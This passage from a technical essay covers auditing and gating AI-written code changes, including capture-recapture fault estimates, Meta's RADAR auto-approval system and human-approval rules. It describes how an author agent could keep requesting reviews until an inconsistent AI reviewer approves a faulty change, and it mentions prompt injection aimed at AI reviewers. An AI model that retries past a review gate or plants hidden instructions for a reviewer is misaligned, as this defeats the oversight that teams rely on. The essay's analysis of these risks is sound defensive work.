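Audits need large samples when escaped faults are rare. If an auditor finds faults in 3 of 200 merged changes, the estimate is 1.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, or 3 to 43 faults per 1,000 changes. That range would include the results both with and without the AI reviewer in the example above, so an audit of this size couldn't show whether the reviewer had helped. It would still show what kinds of fault escape, which the team needs to know to weight its planted faults.

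Auditors miss faults too. If the auditor finds 60% of the faults planted in a test, the 3 faults found in the sample suggest that it contains about 5. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares such estimates with a method that uses two inspectors and records which defects both found.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

That method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch carry marks, the population is probably small.

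With code, each checker "catches" faults. Suppose one checker finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 12 of the faults are the same. The second checker has found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all faults, its 20 must come from a total of 50:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the two checkers have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different faults out of an estimated 50, so about 12 remain. The method is useful because it doesn't require knowing the faults in advance.

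*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends Chapman's variant, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 49 here. Unlike the simpler formula, it gives an answer even when the two checkers find no faults in common.

Both formulas assume that the checkers' misses are independent, and correlated errors make the estimate too low. Suppose the code has 100 faults and two reviewers each find 60, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. By the joint-miss formula, both reviewers miss 28 faults, so together they find 72 and have 48 in common. The estimate is 60 × 60 / 48 = 75 faults in total, so the team would conclude that 3 remain when 28 do. This error is dangerous because reviewers with the same blind spots find many of the same faults, and a large overlap makes the review look thorough.

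Shen and colleagues' data can be used to test capture-recapture because the total number of wrong changes, 55, is known. Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27, and both rejected 22. Capture-recapture therefore estimates the total at 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36. The two models rejected 34 different changes between them, so the estimate implies that both missed about 2, but they actually missed 21. The correlation between their misses was about 0.57. The models come from one family, but the changes also differed greatly in difficulty. Which change a model was reviewing explained 56% of the variation in catches, while the choice of model and effort explained 5%.

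Some of the 21 may not be real misses. In a later check, Opus 5.5 itself judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checks for something the request does not require. A reviewer could reasonably accept such a change, so the estimate may be more accurate than it looks.

Earlier research found the same bias in inspections by people. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the estimates are too low because inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. They propose correcting the estimates with a factor based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

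Chapman's estimate can be far too low even when neither inspector influences the other. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two equally able inspectors checking documents with 30 faults. When each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any fault, the estimate was typically 3% too low. When a third of the faults were hard, and each inspector had a 5% chance of finding each of those, it was 33% too low. With two-thirds hard, it was 57% too low.

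The estimate can still help with the simpler decision of whether to review the code again. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that using it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reviewing again. The true number of faults is probably higher than the estimate, so if two reviewers have found 20 faults and the estimate is 50, another review is clearly worthwhile. An estimate of 21 would be much weaker evidence for stopping than 50 is for continuing.

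The formula can also overestimate the total when two checks look for different things. A type checker and a person who knows the refund policy may find almost no faults in common, which would make the estimate far too high. The method works best with two checkers that look for the same kinds of fault but are unlikely to share blind spots. Two sessions of one model look for the same kinds of fault, but they are also likely to miss the same ones.

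### Why comments don't measure coverage

Teams often measure an AI reviewer by how many comments it makes, or by the share of its suggestions that authors accept, because those numbers are easy to collect. Neither measures coverage, which is the share of the faults in the code that the reviewer catches (its recall). Suppose the code has 100 faults, and the reviewer makes 500 suggestions, of which authors accept 300. If 290 of the accepted suggestions are about names and style and 10 fix real faults, the acceptance rate is 60% but the coverage is 10%. If the human reviewer would have found 5 of those 10 faults anyway, the cost model should credit the AI reviewer with preventing only 5 escaped faults.

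An AI reviewer may describe a real fault and still accept the change. Shen and colleagues tested three models, each at three effort settings, and the models accepted wrong changes in 290 reviews. In 111 of these, the feedback named the defect that made the change wrong. The models may have treated the defect as outside the scope of the request. A count of useful comments would treat these 111 reviews as successes, even though the reviewer accepted the faulty change.

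A reviewer can also reject a wrong change without identifying its defect. When the models rejected wrong changes, they named the defect in 146 of 205 cases, named part of it in 23 and objected to something else in 36. Some of those other objections may have been justified, but an author who fixes only what the reviewer named could resubmit the change with the original fault still in it. When a team scores its planted faults, it should therefore record a catch only if the reviewer rejects the change for the right reason.

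## Deciding what may block a change and what may merge without a person

Once a team knows roughly what each check catches, it has to decide what happens when a check raises an alarm. The alarm can block the merge, send the change to a person or only appear as a comment. The team also has to decide which changes, if any, can merge without a person's approval.

Few organisations have clear rules for what may block a change and what may merge without a person. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said theirs have clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

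In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% doesn't mean that half of these organisations have given up human review. But 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

### Fixed rules, AI reviewers or people

Some engineers think that only deterministic checks should block a merge. In a post summarised by daily.dev, the software vendor Earthly argues that AI reviewers are too inconsistent to block changes and that a company can't manage them centrally. A reply to Sung's *LLM reviewers are useful, but some PR checks should stay deterministic* (2026) gives a better argument. A rule that misses a fault misses it every time, so the team can reproduce the miss and add a rule that always catches it. An AI reviewer may flag a dangerous permission in one change and overlook it in the next.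 Developers can also contest a rule by pointing to the part that is wrong and asking the team to fix it.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) measured how much the verdicts of Claude models vary in a system that detects and repairs vulnerabilities. The researchers ran each of 26 prompts ten times. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs gave its most common verdict, and only about 8 prompts got the same verdict in all ten runs. If the code differed between runs, some of this variation may come from the code rather than the judgement.

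An author can also easily get past an inconsistent gate by trying again. Suppose an AI reviewer rejects a faulty change in 80% of runs, and the agent that wrote the change can request a new review after each rejection. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A team that lets an AI reviewer block merges should therefore keep each rejection in force until the author fixes the problem or a person dismisses the rejection with a written reason.

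Blocking only on fixed rules also has a drawback, because the author can choose not to fix faults that no rule covers. An AI reviewer could correctly report that the refund function never checks who owns the order, and the author could ignore the comment and merge.

At the other end of the debate, *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can do everything review is for, at lower cost. It also argues that having people review what agents write is a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume and they approve code that looks right, since real scrutiny takes too much effort. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code. A person would read only a summary of what the agents agreed, and step in when the agents are uncertain or the risk is high.

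Parts of this argument are weak. An earlier draft of the paper calls agents' reviews deterministic, but the verdicts described above varied. The draft's main remedy for missed faults is to require several agents to agree, which helps less when their errors overlap. Reviewers also don't always approve agents' code without scrutiny. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, they sent back more changes after the firms started using agents. Monperrus also acknowledges the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text, and nobody has a complete defence against it.

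*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes working without line-by-line review. Martin's rule is never to read the code. Automatic rules block predictable mistakes, and several models review each change, one given only the edits, another the whole project and a third only the specification. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, this includes comparing the scores with what is happening on the field. This kind of testing would also catch the refund of the list price, provided that Martin thought to return something bought in a sale. Martin accepts a little more downtime as a result of working this way.

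Others want a person to approve every change an AI makes. According to SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe*, Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, wants this even when an AI publishes a document. One reason for such a rule is accountability. GitHub tells developers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including code that AI wrote. But people disagree about who is responsible. When LeadDev asked who was accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested it and 14% the person who approved it.

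An approval also doesn't prove that anybody read the code. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of changes without comment. Many of those changes may not have needed any, but an approval without comments looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. Martin keeps control of the requirements. They disagree about routine changes and about who can tell which changes are routine. The refund function depends on a requirement that the agent never received, but nobody could see from the prompt that anything was missing.

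### The arguments in 3,100 documents

To map this debate, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They used a language model to select those about code review, then drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers manually built a causal model from these labels, with 67 relationships between factors such as the volume of code, the depth of review and the quality of the result.

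Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, whether it makes code more or less secure, and whether rules for review slow a team down. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that rules add delay if a person has to approve every change, but that most changes merge faster if a person has to approve only the important ones and the rest go through automatic checks.

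The model also includes a drawback of Martin's approach that no test would reveal. People who look only at requirements and results gradually stop understanding the code, even if they do so carefully. Agarwal and colleagues call this comprehension debt. It makes later changes harder and weakens the team's ability to review.

This evidence doesn't show how many practitioners hold each view, because the researchers deliberately searched for opposing opinions and the sample over-represents outspoken early adopters and companies with something to sell. The model is a set of hypotheses for other researchers to test.

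Agarwal and colleagues also examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes by people. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from inside companies that show the opposite trend. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI.

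A company that requires human approval for every change should specify whether the person who wrote the prompt can give it. On GitHub, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' changes. The comparable figure for changes by people was 21.5%. Agents' changes get less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as an independent reviewer.

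### How Meta merges changes without a person

Meta already merges many changes without human approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers could no longer keep up. In one year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51 = 3.1).

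Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a change). It first checks where a change came from. Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout a codebase. Engineers can approve a deterministic codemod once, and its changes then skip AI review, but each change from a codemod that uses a language model has to pass the later stages separately.

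Other changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine work such as removing unused code, which follows saved prompts called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. A human author needs a suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something breaks.

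The next stage excludes some changes whatever their source. RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, to code that falls under a US law on financial reporting, or to code that requires additional reviews. It also excludes human-written changes that touch certain files or that a reviewer has already rejected.

A machine-learning model then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. A change from a runbook with a good record qualifies if it is among the safest 50% of all changes. Changes from other bots must be among the safest 20%, and changes from people among the safest 5%. Each part of the company can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

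The AI reviewer checks the edits against lists of safe and risky signs. Formatting, extra logging and new tests count as safe, while bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risky. The reviewer accepts a change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is right 80% of the time, so a team that copies the threshold should first compare its own reviewer's scores with how the changes turned out.

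Deterministic validation must also succeed. For changes by people, RADAR checks the results of the server's builds and tests before it calls the AI reviewer.

Approved changes from bots wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. A change by a person can merge immediately, with a human review afterwards. RADAR waives that review if the change meets stricter criteria.

The refund function would not merge automatically. It adds business logic that needs human judgement, so the AI reviewer has to send it to a person.

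### Why RADAR's incident rate is so low

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents. Suppose low-risk changes cause an incident once in 50,000 merges and all others once in 1,000, whoever reviews them. If a system accepts only low-risk changes, they will have one fiftieth the incident rate of the others even if its review finds nothing.

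The risk score alone could explain much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times (0.4 / 0.9), a 13.5-fold difference before any review. The score is mainly meant to predict incidents, which may be why RADAR's advantage is much larger for incidents than for reverts.

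The revert and incident rates are also per reviewed change, and RADAR didn't merge 203,570 of the changes it reviewed. If the rates include those changes, and they led to no reverts or incidents, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

Experts at Meta reviewed all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more relevant to the comparison with people, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. A stronger test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare what goes wrong in each half. Because incidents are so rare, the test would need a very large number of changes or some planted faults.

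Meta also relaxed one risk threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and saw no rise in incidents or reverts. The old threshold may have been stricter than necessary, though Adams and colleagues warn that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be true as written, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%, and if it means they take 330% longer, the reduction is 77%. The reported 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review doesn't have this problem.

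Anthropic's Code Review comments on changes but leaves approval to a person. This stricter limit makes sense because customers can use Code Review on any change, including one to a payment system, while RADAR's reviewer decides only about changes that have already passed several other filters.

### An outage that led to a new approval rule

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending. According to The Stack, the Financial Times cited four employees who said Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, caused it. Amazon disputes this and blames an engineer's misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. The company still introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, but it did not specify who counts as a peer.

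The new rule covers access to production, not merges. An agent that can change production directly can bypass every merge check, so a team should restrict its agents' access before deciding which of their changes need approval.

Accounts of a second case, at Amazon, conflict. The company's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents in which a senior vice president announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement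 and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents. In the one incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

### Limiting the damage after a merge

Whoever approves changes will miss some faults, so a team also needs ways to limit the damage, such as staged releases and rollbacks, both of which Meta uses. In a staged release, the new version first goes to a small share of users while the team watches for errors. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version.

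Staged releases work best for faults that are frequent and obvious. The call to a missing payment method would crash on the first valid refund, and monitoring would detect it within minutes. Rare faults take longer to appear. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance of missing it in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If 1 in 100 refund requests arrives on day 31, the new version must handle about 300 requests for a 95% chance of triggering the fault. A shop that gets 500 refund requests a day would need 60 days if it sent 1% of them to the new version, or three days if it sent 20%.

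Even then, someone has to recognise the refund as wrong, so monitoring needs an oracle, just as testing does. The rule that a refund never exceeds the price paid can also serve as an alert, and it would reveal fault (e) on the first refund of a sale item.

Rolling back doesn't undo everything a fault has done. The shop can restore the old code in minutes, but it can't easily recover money it has already paid to customers, and it can't make a leaked order history private again.

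A third safeguard is deferred review, in which a person reads the change after it has merged. Whether to defer depends on the harm a fault could do in the meantime:

expected harm = chance of a fault × harm per day × days until the review

If a change has a 5% chance of a fault that costs 200 euros a day, and it is reviewed four days after merging, the expected harm is 40 euros. Waiting for a reviewer before merging could easily cost more than that. For a refund function with a 50% chance of overpaying by 2,000 euros a day, the expected harm over the same four days is 4,000 euros. These estimates assume that the review takes place and the reviewer finds the fault, so a deferred review needs a deadline and a named reviewer.

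When a person must approve a change before it merges, a team can reduce the delay by letting reviewers approve it on condition that its tests pass. Google Cloud describes teams in different time zones that do this, which avoids a wait of up to 12 hours for a second review.

### A rule for each kind of change

A team can sort its changes by how much harm the worst plausible fault would do, whether the team could undo that harm, and whether it has a strong oracle that doesn't come from the generator.

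The size of a change is a poor guide to its consequences. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its services that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The part of the code being changed is often a better guide. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes merge without human review, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses that freedom until their record improves.

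Osmani also considers how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Several people may have to maintain the refund function for years, which is a reason for one of them to read it even if all the checks pass.

The agent that wrote a change shouldn't decide which category it belongs to. Fixed rules can sort most changes, for example by sending every change in the refund folder to a person. An AI reviewer can then move a change only into a stricter category. This partly settles the argument about blocking, because a false alarm takes a person a few minutes to clear and doesn't stop a correct change indefinitely.

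For the shop, the rules could look like this:

| Change | Consequence of a fault | Can the shop undo it? | Oracle | What it needs to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a function that nothing uses | Small | Yes | Strong: build and tests | Passing checks |
| Reword the message "The refund period is over." | Small | Yes | Weak: no test for tone | Passing checks and AI review, with a human review within a week |
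| Speed up the product search, keeping its results the same | Medium | Yes | Strong: the old code | Passing checks and AI review, then a staged release |
| Reorganise the refund function after it has approved tests | Large | Only the code | Strong: approved cases and the old code | Approval by the code owner, who can concentrate on the test results |
| Extend the refund window to 45 days | Large | Only the code | Weak until somebody supplies new cases | Approval of the new cases by the person who handles refunds, and of the code by its owner |
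| Merge the refund function as the agent first wrote it | Large | Only the code | Weak: the policy is not written down | Answers about the price and the window, tests based on them, and approval by the code owner |

The type checker should block the agent's first version because of the missing method, and the static analyser should block it because of the injection. If the AI reviewer reports the missing ownership check, the code owner has to look at it. The person who handles refunds answers the questions about the 30-day window and the sale price, and the agent turns the answers into tests that block any later change that fails them. A staged release with a daily cap on the total paid out would limit the cost of any fault that these checks and reviewers all missed.
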